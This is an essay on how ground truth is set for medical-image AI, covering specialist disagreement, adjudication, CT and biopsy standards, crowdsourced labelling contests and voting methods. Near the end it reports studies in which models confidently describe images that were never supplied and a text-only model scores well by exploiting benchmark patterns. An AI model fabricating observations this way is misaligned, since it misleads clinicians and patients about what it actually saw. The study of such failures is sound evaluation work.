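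The three most senior radiologists later reviewed every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority which errors were critical. The share of MAIRA-X reports with a critical error fell from 4.7% to 3.1%, and the share of the radiologists' original reports fell from 3.0% to 1.2%. The gap barely changed in percentage points, but MAIRA-X went from about one and a half times the radiologists' rate of critical errors to about two and a half times. How a study handles disagreement can therefore affect both the error rates and how a model compares with specialists.

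### Is the disagreement only about wording or trivia?

Specialists can appear to disagree when they are only using different words for the same thing. Pathologists in M-Path could choose from more than 50 diagnostic terms, and two of them could easily use different terms for a lesion they would treat the same way. A scheme called MPATH-Dx sorts these terms into five classes. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* cites a test in which 16 specialists diagnosed 48 skin lesions and the researchers translated their answers into these classes. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was about 0.7. That is good agreement, but synonyms can't explain the remaining disagreement, because the classes already group them together.

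A yes-or-no question leaves even less room for differences in vocabulary. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 expert breast pathologists from the United Kingdom and Ireland judged whether atypia was present in ten difficult cases, with a kappa of 0.22. After two meetings to discuss the cases in detail, those who took part still split on six of the ten. On one case, a vote of 10 to 3 in favour of atypia became 6 to 3 against it. These experts were disagreeing about the cells rather than the terminology, though ten cases picked for their difficulty can't show how often this happens in practice.

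The MAIRA-X reviewers were told not to make changes of style, so wording should explain little of their disagreement. It is explained more by how minor most of the errors were. The reviewers flagged an average of 0.29 errors in each of the model's reports, of which 0.06 were critical, so about four in five were minor. A developer could reasonably ignore a dispute over a minor error, such as whether to mention a healed fracture. But the reviewers also disagreed about which errors were critical. The trainees gave the lowest score more often than the senior radiologists did, and the senior review removed about a third of the critical verdicts on MAIRA-X's reports.

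Some disagreements matter to patients. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists at a melanoma centre re-examined 121 skin lesions that other pathologists had already diagnosed. The final diagnosis was radically different in 25% of the cases, and five lesions went from benign to melanoma. If the second diagnosis was correct, the first would have left those five patients with an untreated cancer. The rate for ordinary lesions is probably much lower, because the centre had chosen cases that needed a closer look and had clinical findings as well as the slides.

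In borderline cases, there may be no fact that would show which specialist was right. Commentary on the breast biopsy study, quoted by CLP, describes breast disease as a continuum from normal tissue to invasive cancer, whereas treatment depends on putting each patient in a category. Two pathologists can see the same cells and still put the boundary in different places. A biopsy can often settle a disagreement between radiologists about a lump, but pathologists who disagree about atypia are already looking at the biopsy.

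## What can settle a claim when readers disagree?

When radiologists disagree about an opacity, a developer can set the reference standard by accepting one radiologist's report, counting votes, or having the radiologists discuss the case. The developer can also use evidence from outside the image, such as a better scan, a biopsy, or what later happens to the patient.

| Reference standard | Cost | What it can settle | How it errs |
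|---|---|---|---|
| A single report | Almost nothing if the hospital already has it | Findings that are plain on the image | Contains one reader's mistakes; may leave out things the reader saw |
| Majority vote | Several separate readings | Slips by one reader | Repeats any mistake that most readers make |
| Adjudication | The same readings, plus time for discussion | Overlooked details; differences over definitions | A persuasive reader can sway the others |
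| A better imaging method, such as CT | Another scan and someone to read it | Whether something is there, and where | Covers only patients whose doctors ordered the scan |
| Biopsy | An invasive procedure and a pathologist | What kind of tissue it is | Covers mostly suspicious lesions; pathologists disagree |
| Later outcome | Months or years of follow-up | Whether a disease appeared or progressed | The disease may have started after the image; treatment changes the outcome |

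### What discussion adds to a vote

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 usable photographs. They then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until all three accepted one grade.

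The discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. By the final grades, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of them (11.9%), grading 22 of those as "no retinopathy". The panel discussed only disputed photographs, so at least one specialist must have disagreed each time, and a vote would have discarded that specialist's opinion.

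Working alone, the specialists caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the 210. The panel's final grades score 100% by definition, and no outside test confirmed that the panel was right after its discussion. One specialist's original grades were closer to the final ones than the other two specialists' grades, but we can't tell from the figures whether that specialist was the best at grading or the most persuasive.

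Some evidence suggests that the discussion mostly corrected real mistakes. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 cases where their majority grade differed from the panel's. In 69 cases the cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot. Another 39 involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, and in 33 of these the ophthalmologists had graded the disease too high. People can easily overlook a red dot but can usually confirm it once someone points to it, so the panel was probably right about most of the microaneurysms.

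Other disagreements were about where one grade ends and the next begins. The specialists resolved many of these by agreeing on more precise definitions than the official scale gives. These definitions make the labels more consistent, but another panel could reasonably have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

The choice of standard also changed how much a model seemed to improve. Krause and colleagues scored their models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random diseased photograph above a random healthy one. One round of changes raised the AUC from 0.960 to 0.986 when the standard was the adjudicated grades, but less than a third as much, from 0.978 to 0.986, when it was the majority vote.

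Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time. Krause and colleagues limited that time by adjudicating only 3,737 images, about 0.2% of the number they trained on, and using them as a development set to choose the model's settings.

Discussing a photograph cannot give specialists information that the photograph lacks. Diabetes can also make the centre of the retina swell, and doctors generally need stereoscopic images or a cross-sectional scan to diagnose this properly. The panel looked for fatty deposits near the centre as a substitute, so three specialists could agree completely about the deposits and still be wrong about the swelling.

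### When a CT scan contradicts the radiograph

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) judged the same AI-written reports both by specialists' opinions and by CT. The 478 patients in the study came to the emergency department of a Seoul hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest radiograph and a CT scan on the same day. Five models built for medical images each wrote a report for each patient from the radiograph alone.

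Three thoracic radiologists rated these reports and the hospital's original one without knowing who or what had written each, giving 1,434 ratings per source. They used RADPEER, a peer-review scale on which the worst score, 3b, means an unacceptable and clinically significant miss. They also judged whether each report was usable with at most minor edits. Afterwards, one radiologist read each CT scan, and software extracted the findings from the reports for comparison.

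| Source of the report | RADPEER 3b | Usable with at most minor edits | Reported an opacity when CT showed one | Reported an opacity when CT showed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 60.7% | 14.9% |
| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 5.3% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 29.4% |
| MedGemma (Google DeepMind) | 16.8% | 71.4% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 24.5% | 65.6% | 51.4% | 17.2% |
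| MedVersa (Harvard) | 25.9% | 63.7% | 39.3% | 13.1% |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 43.0% | 41.1% | 16.3% | 10.9% |

MedGemma ranked second among the five models in the reviewers' ratings. But it reported opacities in more than half of the patients whose CT scans showed none. If missed opacities and false alarms count equally, it falls to fourth. Its reports had a median of 275 words and tended to list many possibilities, so a reviewer looking for a missed finding would seldom have found one. MedGemma still ranked second when its reports of fluid around the lungs were checked against CT, so the ranking also depends on the finding.

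AIRead's lead over the radiologists is also smaller on opacities when judged by CT. It found 44 more of the 257 than they did but raised 32 more false alarms. It was clearly better on fluid around the lungs, however. Both senior authors hold shares in the company that makes AIRead, although a colleague with no ties to the company controlled and analysed the data.

CT is not a perfectly fair standard for a report on a radiograph. The hospital radiologists' reports had a median of five words and mentioned only 16 of the 75 enlarged hearts. Some radiologists may have noticed an enlarged heart but left it out as unimportant in an emergency. Other findings barely show on a radiograph, and neither the models nor the radiologists reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs). A strike also increased the radiologists' workload for part of the study. But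 some of them may have seen the CT scan before finishing their report.

The hospital radiologists called 156 of the radiographs normal, but only 78 patients had a normal CT scan. At least half of those 156 radiographs therefore came from patients whose CT showed an abnormality, though not necessarily one that explained their symptoms.

The preprint of *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a 66-year-old woman with a fever. All the readers interpreted her radiograph as normal, but CT then showed faint hazy areas in both lungs that suggested an atypical pneumonia. A majority vote would have labelled the radiograph normal, and a panel like the one in the retinopathy study would not have discussed it because nobody disagreed. Lingshu's report mentioned a breathing tube that wasn't there. A lay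 rater would have been more likely to catch that error than to see the pneumonia.

Whether the CT result should decide the label depends on the claim. "The lungs are clear" would have been false, but "No opacity is visible on this radiograph" may well have been true, and training a model to report an opacity there would teach it to guess. A developer could ask specialists to re-examine the radiograph beside the CT scan and say whether the haze is visible. The developer would still need to treat their answer with some caution, because people who know where to look may persuade themselves that they see something.

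### Biopsies and later outcomes

Everyone in the emergency-department study had a CT scan because a doctor had ordered one, so the results may not apply to patients whose doctors saw no need for a scan. Biopsies have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people have a mole examined, and doctors biopsy the 100 that look most suspicious. Pathologists find 30 melanomas, but five more are among the 900 moles that nobody biopsied. A model that flags all 30 and none of the five would appear to catch every melanoma, when it caught 30 of 35, or 86%.

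A biopsy identifies only the tissue that the doctor removed, and a needle can miss the abnormal part. Pathologists also disagree, so a developer who uses one pathologist's report as the answer for a borderline mole is again relying on a single reader.

Waiting avoids some of these problems. If a small spot in the lung has not changed after several years, it is unlikely to be an aggressive cancer, and doctors can learn this without removing it. But the longer the wait, the less the outcome may reveal about the original image. A cancer that doctors find three years after a mammogram may have been present at the time or may have developed since. Treatment also makes the outcome harder to interpret. If a patient with suspected pneumonia takes antibiotics and recovers, the illness may have been pneumonia or a viral infection that would have cleared up anyway.

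### Keeping the disagreement in the label

If there is no outside evidence, a developer can record how the specialists split. When two of three radiologists report an opacity, the label becomes 0.67 instead of "yes". In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) point out that a majority vote gives an image the same label whether 6 of 10 experts report a finding or all 10 do.

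The choice of reference standard can change which model looks better. Suppose three radiologists read ten films, agree on six and split two to one on the other four. Model A contradicts them on one of the unanimous films and matches the majority on all the others. Model B matches all six unanimous readings but agrees with the minority on two of the split films. CT later shows that the majority was right about every film except those two. Model A therefore scores higher against the majority vote, by nine films to eight, but lower against CT, by seven to ten.

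| Standard | Model A's score out of 10 | Model B's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9 | 8 |
| Share of radiologists who agree with the model | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| CT | 7 | 10 |

When answers are scored by vote share, model A loses a full point for contradicting all three radiologists, while model B loses only a third of a point each time it agrees with one radiologist against two. A model that always followed the majority would still score highest, at 8.7, even though CT shows the majority was wrong twice.

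Lionetti and colleagues found similar reversals in real data. They compared how well two older image-recognition networks detected pneumothorax on chest radiographs, each labeled by three radiologists. With majority-vote labels, EfficientNet had an AUC of 0.958 and VGG-16 had 0.928. With vote shares as labels, EfficientNet fell to 0.903, below VGG-16 at 0.924. Pneumothorax is uncommon, so a few disputed films may have determined which network scored higher.

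Dermatologists often give a ranked list of possible conditions instead of one diagnosis, which makes their disagreement harder to record. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues calculate many sets of probabilities that would fit these lists, then check how often a model's answer includes the most probable condition.

In one case from Stutz and colleagues, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a skin cancer. The usual method weights each condition by how highly the dermatologists rank it, then keeps only the top one, which here would be hemangioma. Two models each named three possible conditions. Both would count as correct under the usual method because they included hemangioma, but only model B also included melanoma. With one version of Stutz and colleagues' method,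 model A scored 70% and model B scored 100%.

In at least a quarter of the cases in their data, there was significant uncertainty about the most probable condition. The ranking of their four models also changed when the models had to match the two or three most probable conditions instead of including the top one. But these results depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists, and no level of trust is obviously correct. Consulting more dermatologists would give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but might not resolve the disagreement.

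When specialists split evenly between two diagnoses, a well-trained reader will match a randomly chosen colleague half the time, and so will someone who flips a coin. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that an expert may score no better than a random labeller when the reference answers are very uncertain. A test of only such cases can't show whether a model has any skill.

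To use any of these methods, developers need to keep each specialist's answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with individual dermatologists on a public collection of photographs. In 318 cases, three dermatologists had all judged the photographs good enough to grade, but the format of the released labels made it hard to separate their diagnoses. Only 78 cases could be used in the comparison, and they were more ambiguous than the 240 that were dropped.

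Vote shares also can't reveal a mistake that every reader made. The radiograph of the 66-year-old woman would still have gone into the dataset as 100% normal.

### Claims that no test can settle

For some judgements, there is no further test. Dermatologists who outline a mole on a photograph often put its edge in different places. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes several ways to combine their outlines. Researchers can keep every pixel that anyone marked, only those that everyone marked, or those that most people marked. A method called STAPLE estimates how reliable each person is and weights their outlines accordingly. These methods can produce different edges from the same drawings, and a blurred photograph may not show which edge is right.

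The quality of a description is even harder to settle. The reviewers in Lim and colleagues' study also rated how clearly each report was written. They rated 88.0% of Lingshu's reports good or excellent, compared with 69.7% of MedGemma's, even though Lingshu had the most unacceptable misses. But they agreed poorly with one another about clarity, and one consistently gave MedGemma's long lists low marks. Korean radiologists usually write very short reports, so reviewers in a country with a more descriptive style might have liked the lists better.

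A CT scan can show that a report on a radiograph missed a collapsed lung, but it can't show whether a five-word report describes the radiograph in enough detail. A developer can check part of this by asking whether the report mentions every finding that would change the patient's treatment. To settle the rest, the developer has to decide whether the report is for radiologists, emergency doctors or patients, and ask those readers what they prefer.

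## Can a trained crowd replace specialists?

A trained crowd can sometimes match an individual specialist on a narrow question with a short list of possible answers. Researchers have reported this for identifying signs of congestion on lung ultrasound, types of skin lesion and malaria parasites in blood cells. Each time, they trained people on images with known answers and then combined several people's answers to each new image. However, these crowds often included many medical students, and the tasks were much simpler than checking a paragraph written by a model.

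### How a labelling contest works

DiagnosUs is a phone app on which anyone can compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan and colleagues (2024) used it to label 2,384 six-second lung ultrasound clips from emergency patients. Users looked for B-lines, bright streaks that run down from the lung's lining and suggest congestion. They classified each clip as having no B-lines, separate ("discrete") B-lines, or B-lines that had merged into a band ("confluent").

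Six specialists first labelled 393 of the clips. The app used 195 of these for training, so a user who answered one immediately saw the specialists' majority label. Users got no feedback on the other 198, which were hidden test clips that the researchers later used to compare the crowd with the specialists. Users saw clips in random order and didn't know in advance which ones would affect their prize score, so they had a reason to try hard on all of them. The prizes totalled $1,100, and nobody won more than $25.

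The app also scored each user by the share of their last 50 answers that matched a known label, and it discarded any answer given while their score was below 80%. Over eight days, 426 users gave 99,238 opinions, but only 34,363, from 114 users, passed the filter.

DiagnosUs users agreed with the specialists more often as they practiced, reaching about 80% agreement after about 75 test clips. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment on skin lesions, people weren't told which predictions were right, and they didn't improve. Feedback is a likely reason for the difference, though some of the rise on DiagnosUs may have come from weaker users giving up early.

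The remaining 1,991 clips started without a label. Once one answer led by three votes, or a clip had received 15 opinions, the app adopted the crowd's answer and began using the clip to train and score other users. This saves specialists a lot of work, but it means the skill score partly measures agreement with the rest of the crowd. If the crowd had mislabelled a clip, the app would mark down later users who got it right.

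### Combining the votes

The simplest way to combine answers is to count them. If dⱼ is rater j's answer, the crowd's label is the answer T with the largest value of

votes(T) = Σⱼ 1(dⱼ = T)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Strictly, this is a plurality vote, because with three or more possible answers the winner may have less than half the votes.

A skill-weighted vote takes into account how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. The label is the answer T with the largest value of

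score(T) = log π(T) + Σⱼ log cⱼ(dⱼ | T)

Here π(T) is how common T is among the images, and cⱼ(dⱼ | T) is how often rater j answers dⱼ when the truth is T. Suppose half of all films show an opacity. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, says this film has one, and five others, who are each right 60% of the time, say it doesn't. The first rater's answer multiplies the odds of an opacity by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The other five answers together divide them by (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6. The weighted vote therefore narrowly favors an opacity, whereas a simple vote would be five to one against it.

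The formula also corrects for how readily each rater says "melanoma". If a rater says it for 80% of melanomas and 40% of ordinary moles, that answer only doubles the estimated odds of melanoma. The same answer raises the odds tenfold when it comes from a more cautious rater, who says it for 50% of melanomas and 5% of ordinary moles.

A developer can measure these error rates on images with known answers, or estimate them without known answers using a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the labels using those rates, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. But if most raters share a mistake, the method may accept it as the correct label and rate the people who disagreed as unreliable.

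In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation using training performance*, Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024) compared several voting rules on data from another DiagnosUs contest, in which users sorted 1,511 images of skin lesions into seven types. The researchers measured users' skill on separate training images.

| How the votes were combined | Accuracy | Average accuracy across the seven types |
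|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Votes weighted by each rater's overall accuracy | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Votes weighted by each rater's pattern of mistakes | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Most accurate rater for each image only | 78.0% | 69.0% |

Weighting the raters' votes added little. Using only the best rater barely changed overall accuracy but did much worse on the rarer types of lesion. Keeping the seven best raters for each image and counting their votes equally gave 80.3% accuracy, slightly better than the weighting rules in the table. A developer could reasonably start by selecting raters for skill and counting their votes equally.

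### When pooling makes the answer worse

If seven raters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right when at least four of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ from k = 4 to 7 of C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ

C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. For p = 0.7, the terms for k = 4 to 7 are 0.227, 0.318, 0.247 and 0.082, so the majority is right 87% of the time. For p = 0.4, they are 0.194, 0.077, 0.017 and 0.002, so the majority is right 29% of the time. Adding raters raises the first percentage and lowers the second, to 97% and 17% with 21 raters.

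Pooling therefore helps on images that the typical rater gets right and hurts on images that mislead the typical rater. Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy on the misleading images falls. Suppose each rater labels 80 of 100 films correctly 70% of the time and the other 20 correctly 40% of the time. A single rater would label 64 films correctly on average, and a majority of seven about 76. But on the 20 misleading films, which may be the ones where the developer most needed help, the number of correct labels would fall from eight to about six.

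The calculation also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all seven raters mistake the same rib for an opacity, their votes provide no more evidence than one vote would.

The skin-lesion contest shows how much shared mistakes can matter. A randomly chosen vote was right for 56.9% of the images, and eight votes together for 74.9%. Using all 21 to 25 votes per image only raised accuracy to 78.2%. If all the images had been equally difficult and the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other six types, that many votes would have produced the right label almost every time. More votes from similar people would probably not have fixed many of the remaining errors. Hasan and colleagues also found a pattern in the mistakes: on the training images, users took ordinary moles for melanomas 13.8% of the time but for actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch, only 3.9% of the time.

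### How close crowds come to specialists

In the lung-ultrasound study, how the crowd compares with specialists depends on the reference standard. When Duggan and colleagues used the majority label of all six specialists, the crowd matched it on 87.9% of the test clips and the average specialist on 85.0%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). But each specialist's own vote had helped set that standard, so the researchers also compared each specialist with the majority of the other five. By this "leave-one-out" standard, the crowd scored 87.4% and the average specialist 80.8%, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. The second comparison is fairer, but both measure agreement with specialists' opinions, not with a CT scan or another outside test.

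The crowd's advantage came mostly from clips with nothing to find, which made up 70% of the test. The table uses the six-specialist standard.

| Specialists' majority label | Number of clips | Crowd agreed | Average specialist agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Eighteen of the crowd's 24 disagreements with the standard were on clips with discrete B-lines. There were only 36 such clips, so the crowd's deficit on them may be due to chance (p = 0.09). Pooling users' answers would also produce a deficit if the typical user misjudges faint streaks, but the study doesn't report individual users' accuracy by clip type. If the three clip types are weighted equally, the crowd scores slightly below the average specialist by the first standard (76.1% against 78.2%) and above by the second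 (76.9% against 71.2%).

Seven filtered opinions per clip were enough to get close to the crowd's best result. When at least 80% of the crowd agreed on a clip, their label matched the specialists' 96% of the time. Duggan and colleagues suggest accepting the crowd's label when agreement is high and sending the other clips to specialists. Those specialists may disagree too, since the original six agreed with one another much less on clips where the crowd had disagreed with most of them.

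Crowds can also mark features on an image. In a follow-up study, *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-Line Segmentation*, Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023) asked users to mark each B-line on still frames, and collected 21,154 annotations from 214 annotators in two and a half days. A majority vote wouldn't work because the lines were all in slightly different places. The researchers instead took the drawings of the five highest-scoring users for each frame, grouped lines that lay close together, kept the groups that more than half of the annotators had contributed to, and averaged the lines in each. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result scored 0.755 against the specialists' consensus, compared with 0.643 for an individual specialist. The crowd was also closer on the number of lines, with a mean squared error of 0.239 against 0.308.

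These comparisons set a group of users against one specialist at a time, but specialists also improve when their answers are pooled. *Combining Dermatologists' Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that the combined opinions of three independent professionals outperformed the best individual. The ultrasound study doesn't show whether a crowd matches a panel, because the panel's verdict was the reference standard. A developer who can afford three specialists per image might still get better labels from them than from a crowd.

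The evidence on skin lesions has a stronger reference standard. Duhaime, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals in diagnostic accuracy*, ran the contest that Hasan and colleagues later reanalysed. Their crowd was right on 78.1% of the images, while dermatologists with at least ten years' experience scored 74.7% in an earlier study. Biopsies had confirmed all the cancers, and the benign labels came from biopsies, a special microscope, expert consensus or follow-up. However, the crowd had the advantage of being able to practise with feedback on about 10,000 images from the same collection.

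Malaria is an easier case. In *Distributed Medical Image Analysis and Diagnosis through Crowd-Sourced Games*, Mavandadi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2012) recruited 31 non-experts to play a game in which they "killed" infected red blood cells with a syringe. Players first had to score over 99% on a training game with 261 cells, repeating it if necessary. The main game included cells with known labels to track each player's error rates. In the largest experiment, the pooled answers of 20 players matched the reference labels on 98.8% of 7,045 cells and correctly identified 97.8% of the infected ones. Most of the reference labels came from one infectious disease expert.

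Software had already cut out each cell and shown it as a separate image, so players didn't have to search a slide. Their task was mostly recognition, one of the four steps in checking a claim. *A Review on the Applications of Crowdsourcing in Human Pathology* (2017) reports similar results from larger games, including one with over 2,000 players and another in which more than 6,000 volunteers counted parasites.

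### Who is in the crowd, and who reports its results

The DiagnosUs results may not apply to ordinary lay raters. In the ultrasound contest, 64.7% of the opinions that passed the skill filter came from users who reported medical experience. In the skin-lesion contest, 56.5% of participants were medical students, and only 10.3% of participants said they had no medical experience. Most participants had no dermatology experience, so they were still non-specialists, but a medical student knows a good deal more about skin than the average person. The malaria players are more like the lay raters who judge model answers.

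Much of this research also comes from people with a financial interest in it. Centaur Labs, which makes DiagnosUs, sells labelling to medical institutions. Its chief executive, Erik Duhaime, co-wrote the ultrasound, line-drawing and skin-lesion studies and the reanalysis of voting rules. Mike Jin, an employee with shares in the company, was one of three people responsible for the statistics in the ultrasound study. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) also lists the company among its affiliations. It found good agreement between a crowd and experts on six broad groups of visual features in skin lesions.

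Four university researchers without such ties have reported similar results. Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, showed 4,216 images to 1,245 raters and concluded that non-experts as a group were as accurate as experts. But the researchers recruited partly through scientific meetings and mailing lists, so their raters weren't a sample of the public either.

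Published results may also overstate how well crowdsourcing works, because researchers may be less likely to publish failed attempts. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023) cites a survey of 57 papers on crowdsourcing in medical imaging, most of which found it workable, often for outlining structures. Many of the papers didn't report how annotators were recruited, paid or trained, which makes it hard for a developer to repeat what worked.

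### Where crowds have fallen short

A contest can produce poor labels even with many users, a skill filter and cash prizes. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 1,327 DiagnosUs users to judge Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale, from close-up photographs of skin lesions. The users gave 65,024 answers that passed the filter. Their pooled labels matched the type that dermatologists had assigned in person only 55.8% of the time, and 36.1% of the time for type IV.

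The scale describes how easily skin burns and tans, and the dermatologists had assigned types based on what patients told them about this. Two people with the same skin colour can tan differently, so the photographs didn't contain all the information needed, and pooling raters' answers couldn't supply the rest. The app accepted a label if it had at least three qualified answers and 70% of them agreed, so it could accept a wrong label that most raters agreed on.

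*CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faults in image datasets, tested a task closer to checking a model's answer. Medical crowd workers flagged near duplicates, off-topic pictures and wrong labels among skin images. On a sample that three dermatologists also checked, the crowd agreed with the dermatologists' majority on 96% of the images for duplicates and off-topic pictures, but on only 67% for wrong labels. *CleanPatrick* presents these figures as evidence that a careful protocol works even for complex tasks. Given the 67% agreement, that seems too generous for wrong labels. Flagging them is much like checking a model's diagnosis, since both involve deciding whether a given diagnosis fits an image.

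Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted blood cells from patients with sickle cell disease reasonably well. In *Crowdsourced human-based computational approach for tagging peripheral blood smear sample images* (2025), five workers' pooled answers scored 0.90 on one measure, while an automated method scored 0.95. The crowd was comparable to the best software only where the workers strongly agreed. For a task like this, a developer may need people only to label the software's training examples.

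If only the doubtful images go to a stronger checker, confident mistakes can go uncorrected. In their malaria study, Mavandadi and colleagues had software label all 5,055 cells, then gave players only the 459 about which it was least confident. This cut the players' work by about 90%, and overall accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 98.5%. But the number of infected cells missed rose from 23 to 50 out of 471, because the software had confidently labeled some infected cells healthy and no person checked them. Similarly, if specialists reviewed only the ultrasound clips on which the crowd disagreed, they would not see a clip in which nearly everyone had overlooked the same faint B-line.

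Using experts instead of a crowd still leaves the problem of combining their answers. *CytoCrowd* (2026) contains 446 microscope images of cells with conflicting annotations from several experts, and its tests show that merging the annotations is still difficult. Its reference answers come from one expert, so a merging method might score lower for differing from that person's habits.

### From fixed labels to a model's answer

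Specialists still have to supply the answers that train and test the crowd. In the ultrasound study, the six specialists spent an average of 1.7 hours each labelling 393 clips, about ten hours in total, to prepare a crowd for one question with three possible answers. That effort is worthwhile if there are 100,000 more clips to label, but less so if the next batch of images raises a different question. CheXthought, the chest X-ray study, sorted findings into 14 categories. At ten hours per category, preparing a crowd for all of them would take 140 hours of specialists' time. Rare findings would take longer, since a finding that appears on one film in 100 would appear only about four times in 393 films.

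Contests suit tasks that repeat, which is also why volunteers can identify species or map land cover in a similar way. A model's answers vary far more. One answer may be that there is a faint opacity in the lower right lung, and the next that a catheter tip is slightly too high. Practising on opacities doesn't teach users to judge catheters, and their skill scores for opacities don't show whether they can.

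A developer could break each answer into claims and ask the crowd to vote on those that match a question the crowd has trained for. "There is a pleural effusion" could become a yes-or-no question, with its own training films and hidden tests. "The appearance is somewhat more suggestive of infection than of fluid" is harder to convert, because specialists might not agree on what would make it false. Voting also can't reveal a finding that the model left out.

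When a crowd votes on which of two whole answers is better, the winner may only be the answer that sounds better. In Xu and colleagues' melanoma experiment, laypeople tended to follow fluent explanations even when the AI was wrong. If each of seven raters independently has a 60% chance of preferring a polished but false answer to a true one, the majority will choose the false answer 71% of the time. A skill filter could remove the raters who fall for such answers, but only if specialists had already judged enough similar pairs to identify those raters.

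## Does a right answer show that the model used the image?

A right answer is only weak evidence that the model used the image, because the question often hints at the answer. Gurram (2026) points out in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* that a question like "Is there a polyp?" makes a polyp more likely, since people mostly ask it about images that contain one. Base rates also let a model guess lung cancer without a scan if the question mentions a heavy smoker who has lost weight and is coughing blood. A benchmark may also have patterns that help a model guess, such as correct options that tend to be longer than wrong ones.

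Suppose a model uses the image on 60% of questions and gets 80% of those right. It answers the other 40% from the text alone and gets 60% of those right. Of every 100 questions, it gets 48 right with the image and 24 right without it. A right answer therefore raises the probability that the model used the image from 60% to only 67%.

### Taking the image away without saying so

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a missing chest X-ray and concluded that it was normal. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle,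 both with convincing anatomical detail.

The researchers call such a description a mirage. In a mirage the model invents the whole image, whereas in a hallucination it adds a false detail to a real one. The answer that comes with a mirage may still be correct, and it reads the same as an answer based on a real image.

They then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and divided the two accuracies:

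mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This percentage, the mirage score, overstates how much the models knew because it counts lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model answered 75% of them correctly with the images and guessed at random without them, it would get about half right without them and have a mirage score of 67%.

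Some of the paper's other figures also show a smaller effect. Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images (32%) without seeing the images, and 69% with them, which gives a mirage score of 47%. The images added about 37 percentage points, which conflicts with the paper's claim that every model's accuracy without images exceeded what the images added. The figures may come from different runs.

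Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest radiographs without seeing them. They trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest radiograph benchmark. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every frontier model they tried and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

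The small model cannot read radiographs, so its score reflects how the benchmark was written. It had 100,000 examples from which it could learn the question writers' habits, while the radiologists had to rely on the films. A developer who saw only the scores would have wrongly chosen the model over the radiologists to read films in a hospital.

### Why asking a model to guess gives a different result

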